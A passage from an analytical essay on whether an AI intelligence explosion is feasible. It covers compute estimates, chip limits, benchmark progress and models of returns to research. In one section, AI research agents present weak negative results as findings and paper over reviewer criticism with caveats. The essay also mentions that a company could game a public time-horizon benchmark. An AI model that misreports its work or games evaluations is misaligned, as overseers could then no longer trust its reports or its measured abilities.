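His critics mostly attack this part of the argument. One commenter says that it assumes its conclusion, since nobody knows whether the information in a 2022 language model is enough for human-level language ability. Cannell objects that the amount of information in a network doesn't determine how large an efficient network has to be. A compressed network has to use nearly all its numbers for every answer, whereas a large, sparse one can use only a few. Compression therefore saves memory but requires more arithmetic. Cannell calculates that a machine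 that had to keep all 10¹⁴ synapses would need about 100 RTX 4090s just to read them fast enough.

Another commenter, an engineer who works on chips for AI inference, multiplied 68 billion neurons by 1,000 connections and 1,000 updates a second. He calculated that 17 H100s could do the arithmetic, but that the weights would take up 68 terabytes. His final estimate was about 960 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. The chips alone would cost $24 million.

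Byrnes replied that if the brain's bulky storage saved a lot of arithmetic, the brain should need much less arithmetic than a language model. He compared one forward and one backward pass through GPT-3 with 0.3 seconds of activity in the brain's language areas. By Cannell's count, the two passes take about 8 × 10¹¹ operations and the brain activity takes 3 × 10¹¹ to 3 × 10¹², so they are about equal. Cannell thinks the brain gets a different benefit from its size, because a larger network can learn from less data, and a person learns language from perhaps a hundredth as much text as GPT-3.

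This part of the dispute depends on how much a human-level AI has to learn while it works. Byrnes now accepts that spare capacity helps with learning, because it lets the network keep track of many hypotheses, most of which will turn out to be false. He guesses that this matters for less than 1 per cent of the signals at synapses and that a much smaller network could handle the rest.

Whether human-level AI needs one graphics card or a thousand data-centre chips would matter a great deal to a government trying to control who can run it, but it matters less for whether the hardware for an intelligence explosion exists. Even if each system needed its own thousand chips, ten million chips could run 10,000 systems.

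### What language models use

Language models provide a way to estimate the requirement without neuroscience. Producing one token takes about two FLOPs for each active parameter. Many models divide most of their parameters into groups, called experts, and activate only a few groups for each token. The arithmetic therefore depends on the number of active parameters, but all the parameters have to fit in memory.

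AI companies rarely publish the size of their best models. Nesov expected the largest ones to have tens of trillions of parameters by the end of 2026. At half a byte each, 20 trillion parameters would take up ten terabytes, the memory of 125 H100s or 35 Blackwell Ultras. A model of that size would have a fifth as many parameters as the brain has synapses, by the lower estimate.

Half a byte, or four bits, may be enough for each parameter. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that converting the language model DeepSeek-R1 from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers changed its score on a broad knowledge test from 85 to 84, and on a mathematics test from 89 to 91. Peak inference speed on Blackwell chips was three times as high with 4-bit numbers.

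A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token. At 50 tokens a second, faster than most people read, it needs 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of the range Carlsmith gets by counting spikes at synapses. Chan and colleagues count 500,000 tokens as a researcher's working day. That many tokens would take 10¹⁷ FLOPs, which an H100 could do in 100 seconds at full speed.

Memory bandwidth limits how quickly any one copy can work. At one byte per parameter, the chips have to read 100 gigabytes to produce each token. Eight H100s together read about 27 terabytes a second, so they can produce at most about 270 tokens a second for one user if they generate tokens one at a time. Serving many users at once makes better use of the arithmetic circuits but doesn't raise this limit.

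Long tasks need more memory. In a standard transformer, the model stores some data about every earlier token and reads it again for each new one. If this takes 100 kilobytes per token, the model has stored 50 gigabytes by the end of a 500,000-token task. That is more than half of what an H100 can hold, and most of it can't be shared with copies working on other tasks. Reading the stored data for every new token would take one H100 about an hour in total, far longer than the 100 seconds needed for the arithmetic. Developers reduce the storage and reading time by compressing the data or having the model summarise and discard old material.

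Even if an artificial researcher needed one chip-hour to do a day's work, that work might cost only a few dollars. Byrnes noted in 2023 that anyone could rent eight A100s for less than $10 an hour. At one chip-hour per day of work, ten million H100s running around the clock could do 240 million days of work every day.

Like Chan and colleagues' estimate, that calculation applies to human-level AI only if such AI needs about as much computation as today's systems. It might need much more, but the computation needed for a given ability has been falling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, falls by a factor of about 3.2 a year. The estimate comes from the prices of a small set of publicly available models over a short period, so the true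 rate could be quite different.

### Training takes more than running

A system has to be trained before it can run. One way to estimate the computation needed for training is to count the operations a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs 10²⁴ operations in 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent use could perform the same number in seven hours.

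Current AI systems learn much less efficiently than this. Byrnes compares the computation needed to train a system with the computation needed to run one copy for a year. For a human engineer who starts work at 20, the ratio is about 20. For AI it could be several hundred million. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2022 that whoever created the first human-level AI could use the computing power used to train it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. A comment on *Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong post on how many copies of a human-level AI could run at first, cites this estimate.

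Carl Shulman, who researches the future of AI, has suggested an explanation for the difference. A network as large as the brain might learn best from millions of years of experience, but early humans would have died of other causes long before they could benefit. Byrnes thinks this is partly right but doubts that it is the main reason. He expects the brain's learning method to be different enough that the rules for training language models don't apply to it.

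*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* uses "compute overhang" to mean that enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before the software does. Expensive training makes the first human-level AI harder to create but leaves its developer with enough chips to run a great many copies. If training costs as little as raising a person, more developers could create human-level AI, but the first one wouldn't necessarily have chips for millions of copies.

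The best-known forecast to base training requirements on brain estimates comes from a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy. She multiplied Carlsmith's central figure for running a brain by ten, to allow for AI being less efficient, then estimated in several ways how much computation it would take to train a system of that size. The estimates ranged from about 10²⁴ FLOPs, for one human lifetime, to about 10⁴¹, for the whole evolution of animals with brains. She gave most weight to estimates in between, which extrapolated from how much data AI systems need as they get larger. She then projected when better algorithms, cheaper chips and larger budgets would make the training affordable. Her median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution, was about 2050.

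Carlsmith's uncertainty about the brain's computation spans a few orders of magnitude, while the methods for estimating training computation differ by 17 orders of magnitude. Better neuroscience could therefore have reduced only a small part of the forecast's uncertainty.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2021 that the amount of computation the brain uses is a poor guide to how much a machine that works differently will need. Byrnes quotes Yudkowsky's claim that a superintelligence could probably design a program with human-level intelligence for a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Byrnes doubts this because a 286 can use at most 16 megabytes of memory, which seems too little to hold what such a program would have to know.

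In 2022 Cotra brought her own median forward to about 2040. Her original assumption that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for training every two to three years now looks too cautious. Tadepalli combines four estimates of progress, three of them from training, and gets a factor of about 2.5 a year, which is a halving every nine months. Over five years, that rate reduces the requirement by a factor of about 100, compared with 4 for a halving every two and a half years.

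### Are chips near their physical limits?

Tim Dettmers argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) that debates about AI ignore the physical reality of computation. He complained that most people who think about superintelligence and scaling treat them as philosophical thought experiments, although "computation is physical" (*Quoting Tim Dettmers*, 2025). His main concern is the movement of data, according to The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). Ordinary chips keep memory and processor apart, so data has to move between them before the chip can use it, a constraint known as the von Neumann bottleneck.

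Moving one bit a millimetre along a wire on a chip takes roughly 10⁻¹³ joules, so moving 10¹⁴ one-byte weights three centimetres would take about 2,400 joules. Doing that 100 times a second would take 240 kilowatts. The brain uses only 20 watts, partly because its synaptic weights stay in place and only the spikes travel. But if 1,000 copies share each reading of the weights, moving them takes only 240 watts per copy. Byrnes adds that electricity is cheap compared with wages. Even a machine that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain would cost about $2 an hour to run, at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

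Dettmers had predicted a slowdown before, in a comment quoted in the discussion of *Comments on The Singularity Is Nowhere Near*. He expected chips to reach hard physical limits "within a couple of years" but still thought a further hundredfold improvement was realistic. Carlsmith's 2020 report used the V100, an Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, as an example of then-current hardware. Blackwell Ultra is about 25 times as fast, which is a large improvement but less than the hundredfold Dettmers thought realistic.

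Some ways of making chips faster will run out. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers makes a chip faster, but developers can halve the number of bits only twice more before they reach one. Slides from a 2026 talk by the computer scientist John Hennessy at Stanford also show demand for computation growing fourfold a year, about twice the rate at which GPUs, the type of chip most used for AI, are improving. Developers have to make up the difference by buying more chips and running them for longer, which takes more power and money.

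Fu replied to Dettmers a week later. According to Together AI's summary of his essay, developers use current chips so poorly that designing software and hardware together could improve performance by another factor of ten. Raising the use of a chip from 5 to 50 per cent would multiply every number in the last column of the table of human equivalents by ten. This improvement is also limited, because developers can't use more than 100 per cent of a chip.

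The two positions are compatible, because chips could be close to their physical limits while developers leave most of their existing capacity unused. Fu's point matters more for a software-driven explosion, because making better use of a fixed stock of chips counts as a software improvement. AI systems could do some of that work by writing more efficient code. Dettmers's argument would matter more if human-level AI needed far more computation than existing chips provide, because manufacturers might then be unable to close the gap.

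## Whether current AI techniques approach general intelligence

An intelligence explosion requires software that can do research, as well as enough chips to run millions of artificial researchers. The techniques assumption is that today's methods will produce that software. The best systems of late 2026 get nearly perfect scores on tests that AI systems failed only months earlier. The evidence that they can carry out an open-ended research project alone is much weaker.

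### How developers build current systems

AI companies build their leading systems in two main stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, and it picks up grammar, facts and much else that helps with prediction. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Reinforcement learning works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can do the scoring.

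The finished model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, so it can use more computation on harder problems. Developers also connect it to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and call the result an agent. The model's weights usually stay fixed after training, so anything new has to fit in its context window, the text it can process at once. An agent can get around this limit by saving notes or by compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter version.

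People who argue about whether "scaling" is enough often mean only scaling pretraining, the first stage of training. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that models with pretraining alone still do poorly on the puzzles the foundation has used since 2019, which involve working out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and take a person about 30 seconds each. Models improved when they used long chains of reasoning. The critics who doubted that larger pretraining runs would solve these puzzles were right, but developers found this other technique within a few years.

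### Three definitions of general intelligence

Perhaps the most common definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is skill across the range of tasks people do. By this definition, whether current systems approach AGI depends on which tasks are included, since they do far better at computer work than at physical tasks such as making coffee. In 2023 Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 because it could solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. The same year, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI that separate how well a system does a task from how many kinds of task it can do. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that this debate has largely ignored the research on general intelligence in people.

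In 2019, François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. He argued that skill itself is the wrong measure, because a developer can make a system skilled at any one task with enough training data. The foundation accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult on ten broad abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total score. The abilities come from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, and the tests are adapted from those psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

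GPT-5 missed 43 points, 17 of them for vision, hearing and speed. Those matter little for AI research, since someone who is slow with a mouse can still design a good experiment. Another 22 were for working memory and storing and retrieving long-term memories, which are much harder to do without. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 per cent overall and still be severely limited by a kind of amnesia. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the systems they tested fail their standard because it requires parity across the whole profile of abilities.

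An intelligence explosion may not require AGI in any of these senses. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "recursive AI" for a system that can do all AI research and development by itself and produce markedly better successors. They note that such a system could arrive before or after AGI.

### Task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can finish, judged by how long the tasks take human experts. In the method introduced by *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR times experts on a set of tasks, has AI agents attempt the same ones, and fits a curve that relates an agent's success rate to the experts' time. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. For OpenAI's o3, a leading model of 2025, it was about 110 minutes. The longest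 horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

By 2026 METR had too few long tasks to measure the best models reliably. To find the task length at which a model succeeds 50 per cent of the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, but only 31 of the 228 tasks in its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) took people eight hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on LessWrong, had earlier objected that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the best models of 2025 fell, and that a company could train for them because their topics were public.

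The human times are uncertain too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) roughly estimates that correcting them would lower the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent. Errors of this kind hardly affect the trend, because if horizons double every four months, a 30 per cent error amounts to two months of progress and a 60 per cent error to about five.

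METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon now doubles every 3.6 months.

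Time horizons on software tasks don't apply to all other tasks. METR (2026) found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer, partly because models at the time had poor perception. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

### Unfamiliar games and hard mathematics

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, applies Chollet's definition to small games on a coloured grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. To score a level, the foundation divides the number of moves a typical successful person needed by the number the AI needed, then squares the result. An AI that takes ten times as many moves scores 1 per cent on that level.

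The best model in March, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. Opus did badly even allowing for the squaring, which exaggerates poor performance. A model that finished only the easy first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as a person, would have scored 6.7 per cent.

Six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to a task), which lets the model carry forward whatever notes it chooses. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long histories. Many news stories compared the 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's score came from the standard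 harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7 per cent.

The standard harness is better for comparing models, but the other harness may better show what Astra can do, since a person would also play badly if they lost their train of thought after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much the other harness's features helped Sol.

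With the second harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, but the run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $340 per game, compared with $13 to $18 for human testers. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often has neither.

Progress in mathematics has been just as fast. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. The best score was about 5 per cent when the test appeared in July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on a corrected and slightly smaller set of problems. With scores this close to the maximum, the test can no longer measure progress. It also doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving.

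### Research without human help

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the part of research that such benchmarks leave out. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, they gave an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of AI usage and additional computing power to find an answer and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

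The agents did all the engineering unaided, but the graders rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like those of the original researchers, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. They finished with more than half their usage budget unused.

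The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach to the question. But the faults were serious, and GPT-5.6 Sol, using different agent software, repeated nearly all of them on one of the papers. The study covered only two research questions, which is too few to estimate how often agents fail, and it predates Astra.

AI agents had appeared to do better in blind review. In 2025 the AI Scientist-v2 system produced three papers for a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues distrust such evidence because developers can submit many papers and report only the successes. Review is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same submissions, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again.

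OpenAI has data on many more tasks. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Some of those interventions may have been unnecessary, but OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant steering. People also still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

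METR found a similar weakness in its November update. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Current techniques have produced systems that are very good at research engineering, but there is little sign yet of one that can direct its own research.

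### Benchmarks and useful work

A common objection to the test results is that benchmarks favour tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, which real work seldom has. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons than METR's. He reports that the length of the tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

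Company data are also biased, because employees choose which tasks to give AI agents. As agents improve, people may give them harder and vaguer tasks, which would hold down the success rate. Still, Chan and colleagues, who think an intelligence explosion is possible, accept that success on benchmarks does not always raise productivity. They also mention that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can complete.

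AI agents score low on newer tests of professional work. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page lists Astra at 15.8 per cent on MBABench 2.0, in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets. But low scores on a new test are weak evidence of a lasting limit, since scores on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath started lower.

There is now some evidence that AI speeds up research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. But that estimate also relies on tasks that are easy to check. The objection is therefore weaker as a claim that AI is of little use in research, but it is still a reason not to assume that an AI with a one-week horizon can do any week of a researcher's job.

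Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from broad ones that are useful across the economy. Narrow capabilities might be enough to accelerate AI research without transforming much else. But they might help with only some kinds of algorithmic improvement, in which case the other kinds would limit progress.

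### Problems unlike the training data

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise well to examples like those they were trained on but poorly to others. *ARC-AGI-3* made a similar claim about reasoning models in spring 2026. It argued that they could automate a field only if their training covered enough knowledge of it and there was an exact way to check the answers. It also argued that human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge of a field in this way.

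Astra's results are strong evidence against the strong form of this objection. The foundation designed the private games to differ from existing video games and from the public examples, and Astra still learned them quickly. However, a developer could have prepared a model by training it on many similar invented games. The foundation suspects that something like this happened, perhaps by accident, with its first two tests. One Google model used the right numerical code for the colours in a puzzle without being told it.

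Even if Astra had practised on similar games, it had to work out each new one. This shows limited generalisation, and AI research may require more. Chan and colleagues think it is an open question how widely learning from checkable feedback generalises. They are optimistic about AI research because agents can often test a change to a program and see the result quickly. Such tests help less with decisions like which new direction to pursue, because the results may take months to appear.

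### World models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a world model, which predicts how the world will respond to an action. He thinks text captures too little of reality for a system to learn such a model from it. He has proposed systems that learn from video and other sensory data, and predict the important features of what will happen next but not every detail.

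He also gave a mathematical argument in 2023. If each token has a small probability e of taking an answer irreversibly off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right only 37 per cent of the time, and one of 100,000 tokens almost never. The formula assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, which is wrong for current agents. They complete tasks that involve hundreds of thousands of tokens, often by running a program and correcting it when it fails.

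The claim about world models is harder to settle. In 2022 Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from the transformer's internal activity, and when they changed that activity, the moves it predicted changed to match. Predicting text can therefore produce at least a simple model of what the text describes.

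Astra is a more impressive example. In its notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games, it used a compact notation it had made up to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote programs that simulated a maze with moving guards and checked the simulation's predictions against what happened. This is best described as building a world model.

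LeCun has not changed his mind. Grids with fixed rules are much simpler than a physical environment such as a kitchen, and if he is right about the physical world, robots will need other techniques. But a software-driven intelligence explosion depends on predicting what programs and training runs will do, and the evidence on that kind of prediction is more favourable to language models.

### Learning on the job

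A model with fixed weights begins every task with the same knowledge unless someone supplies notes, whereas a new employee gradually learns which colleagues to ask, which shortcuts fail and how the company's code works. GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage reflects this limitation. Developers can update the weights after every task, but a network that trains on new material tends to lose some of what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

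The usual reply is that context windows and notes can do the same job. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "contortion", in which one ability covers for the lack of another, and doubt that it will work for tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience. It can work very well for short periods, since Astra mastered each ARC-AGI-3 game without any change to its weights. But over six days, the agents in Kirgis's study lost track of explicit instructions, including limits on the length of the paper. If time horizons of about a working week are confirmed, notes are enough for longer tasks than the critics expected in 2025.

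Companies can also train the next model on the pooled experience of many copies. This works better for knowledge that many copies need, such as how to use a company's tools, than for what a single copy discovers halfway through a project.

### Learning from less data

Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. A person who heard or read 30,000 words a day would encounter about 220 million words in 20 years, roughly 50,000 times fewer. People also learn to drive in tens of hours and can often pick up a card game after watching one hand.

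For familiar subjects, a developer can pay for the extra data because it only has to train a model once and can then copy it. But Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Developers already rely more on problems that models attempt for themselves, which provide almost unlimited practice in mathematics and programming.

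Models have few opportunities to practise research judgement. A model can attempt a million programming exercises, but nobody can give it a million training runs at the largest scale to learn from. This may partly explain why agents are better at engineering than at choosing what to investigate. A person learns such judgement from a few projects, and models trained by a method that needs far more examples could remain weak at it.

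### Why people need fewer examples

Neurons are more complex than the simple units in artificial networks, which might explain the gap. But enough simple units can imitate a complex neuron, so AI may not have to copy this complexity to learn as efficiently. Other animals also learn quickly. A honeybee, with about a million neurons, can learn to associate a smell with sugar after a single trial.

Astra provides a more direct test. It is built from simple units, and it needed fewer moves than a typical person to learn an unfamiliar game. So the same kind of network can learn slowly in pretraining and quickly afterwards, because it can draw on what it learned in pretraining. Complex neurons might still reduce the experience needed for that initial learning. Researchers could test this by training two networks on the same small dataset with equal computation, giving only one of them units that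 work like dendrites. Those units would have to produce an enormous gain to account for a factor of 50,000.

Evolution may better explain why people learn from far fewer examples than AI does. A newborn foal can stand within hours, and people may likewise inherit a tendency to notice objects, faces and speech. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes, which is less than one byte for every 100,000 synapses. That is too little to specify the strength of each connection, but the genome could specify their rough layout and the rules by which they learn. It can't contain any knowledge of programming, though, and people still learn to program from far fewer examples than AI does. If inherited structure is the main explanation, pretraining replaces part of what evolution did, inefficiently but perhaps well enough for general intelligence.

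LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received about 10¹⁴ bytes through the optic nerves, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. On this view, children learn from a lot of data. But much of what the eyes send is repetitive, and people blind from birth learn to speak and reason without it, so vision can't be essential to most of the abilities needed for AI research.

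The brain may also have a better learning algorithm, as Byrnes suspects. People decide what to look at next, ask questions and work out which step made a plan fail, whereas reinforcement learning may give a model a single score for hours of work. Cannell suggests that larger networks learn from less data, which could also explain some of the gap. Molecular memory, if it exists, could explain some of it too.

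People quickly learn subjects that evolution never prepared them for, and the most promising explanation seems to be that they learn with a better algorithm than current AI systems do, though nobody has identified it. This explanation is also the biggest problem for the assumption that current techniques are enough for an intelligence explosion, since someone would have to discover the algorithm first. AI systems that are good at engineering could speed up the search, and the algorithm would probably run on the chips that companies already have.

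### What experts expect

In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, 76 per cent of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, most of them academics. The question did not define a current approach, and someone could answer "unlikely" while expecting a modest new idea to be enough. Respondents also answered before most of the progress in reasoning models.

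In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the probability that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and for the date if that happened. The median probability was 80 per cent. The median date was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions.

The institute's definition required AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system that could automate AI research but was a mediocre lawyer would not qualify. The answers also predate Astra, and the institute has warned that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. Neither survey asked whether current techniques could produce an AI researcher good enough to improve its successors.

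## When human-level AI would set off an explosion

If a company had an AI system that could do everything its human researchers do, and enough chips to run many copies, AI progress would speed up, but it wouldn't necessarily keep speeding up. The copies would make the easiest discoveries first, and later discoveries would take more work. A self-sustaining explosion requires the AI workforce to grow faster than the research gets harder.

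Research usually gets harder. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development all need many more researchers than they once did to progress at the same rate. AI developers have used up some easy gains too. For example, they can remove duplicated text from their training data only once.

### A simple model

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, measured by how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. Let R be all the research anyone has done so far. Suppose that S grows as a power of R:

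S = Rʳ

The exponent r is the returns to research. If r is 1, doubling R doubles S. If r is 2, doubling R quadruples S.

If AI systems do all the research and the number of chips is fixed, the amount of research done each year is proportional to S, so it doubles when S doubles. But R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) to double S again, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. Because that research is done twice as fast, each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

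If r is 1.2, each doubling of S takes 1.78 times as much research as the last, but only 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.7, it takes 2.69 times as much research and 1.35 times as long. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
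|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 1 | the same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 7.2 years | 27 years |

When r is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. If r is 1.2, they take about 4.6 years in total, after which S would be infinite. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When r is below 1, the software keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.

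### What limits do to the curve

Nobody expects S to become infinite. Ord argues that the curve would probably bend well before that, because each cycle of the feedback loop takes time. If each new generation of AI takes at least a month to produce, there can be at most twelve in a year, and twelve finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. If each generation improves on the last by the same factor, growth becomes a fast exponential. It levels off later, as the software approaches the limit set by the chips, the type of algorithm or the training data.

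Training is an obstacle to short generations because the largest runs can take three months or more. Developers can partly avoid this delay by improving an existing model after its main training or by making training more efficient, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far these methods can go.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) also includes a delay between an improvement and its effect on later research. Suppose each gain leads to a further gain 1.5 times as large, but the new system takes six months to arrive. In this model, the gains can't grow by more than a factor of about 1.5 every six months, however many chips or researchers the company adds. A period of acceleration can also end when good ideas within the current approach to AI run out, and resume if someone finds a new approach.

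Because of these limits, it matters how far r is above 1. In the simple model, the percentage growth rate of S is proportional to S^(1 − 1/r), so progress becomes ten times as fast once S has grown by a factor of 10^(r/(r − 1)). That means software must improve by a factor of 100 if r is 2, a million if r is 1.2, and more than 10¹⁵ if r is 1.07. Nobody knows how much better AI software can get, but if r is barely above 1, the software would probably reach its limits before progress sped up much.

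### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson did this in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using how long software efficiency took to double in several areas. Tadepalli reports that their estimates of r range from 1 to 4.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) measured research effort by counting the people who had published in a field. Their central estimates for three areas of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The table compares two of these with estimates by Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) and by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024).

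| Study | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1, and even that estimate has serious problems. Counting authors measures research effort crudely, because a narrow definition of the field leaves out people whose work contributed to it. The estimates also mostly measure how much computation it takes to train a model, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on how much it takes to run a model. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after the main training, so the true value of r could be higher.

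A bigger problem is that computing power grew rapidly over the period these studies cover, so some of the apparent progress in software may have depended on it. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) broke down a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on the scale of training, such as the switch to transformers, made training about 2,700 times as efficient, and the other changes only 2.6 times. If most improvements need ever larger training runs to be useful, progress may stall when the stock of chips is fixed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more hopeful explanation, that researchers looked for methods suited to large training runs because they expected to have more chips. With a fixed stock, they might look for and find different methods.

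The models also have to hold far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold, while an AI workforce might grow that much in months or years. Some problems also have to be solved in sequence, however many researchers there are.

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's results to estimate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. They start with software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months and calculate that progress would be ten times as fast as today's after about a year and a half.

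Their calculation assumes that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. This is odd, because they also say that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work, in which case doubling the workforce would less than double the speed of progress. If doubling the workforce only doubles the speed and r stays at their average of about 1.39, the same acceleration takes about 23 months. That would still be an intelligence explosion, so the conclusion depends much more on r and on whether other bottlenecks appear than on this assumption.

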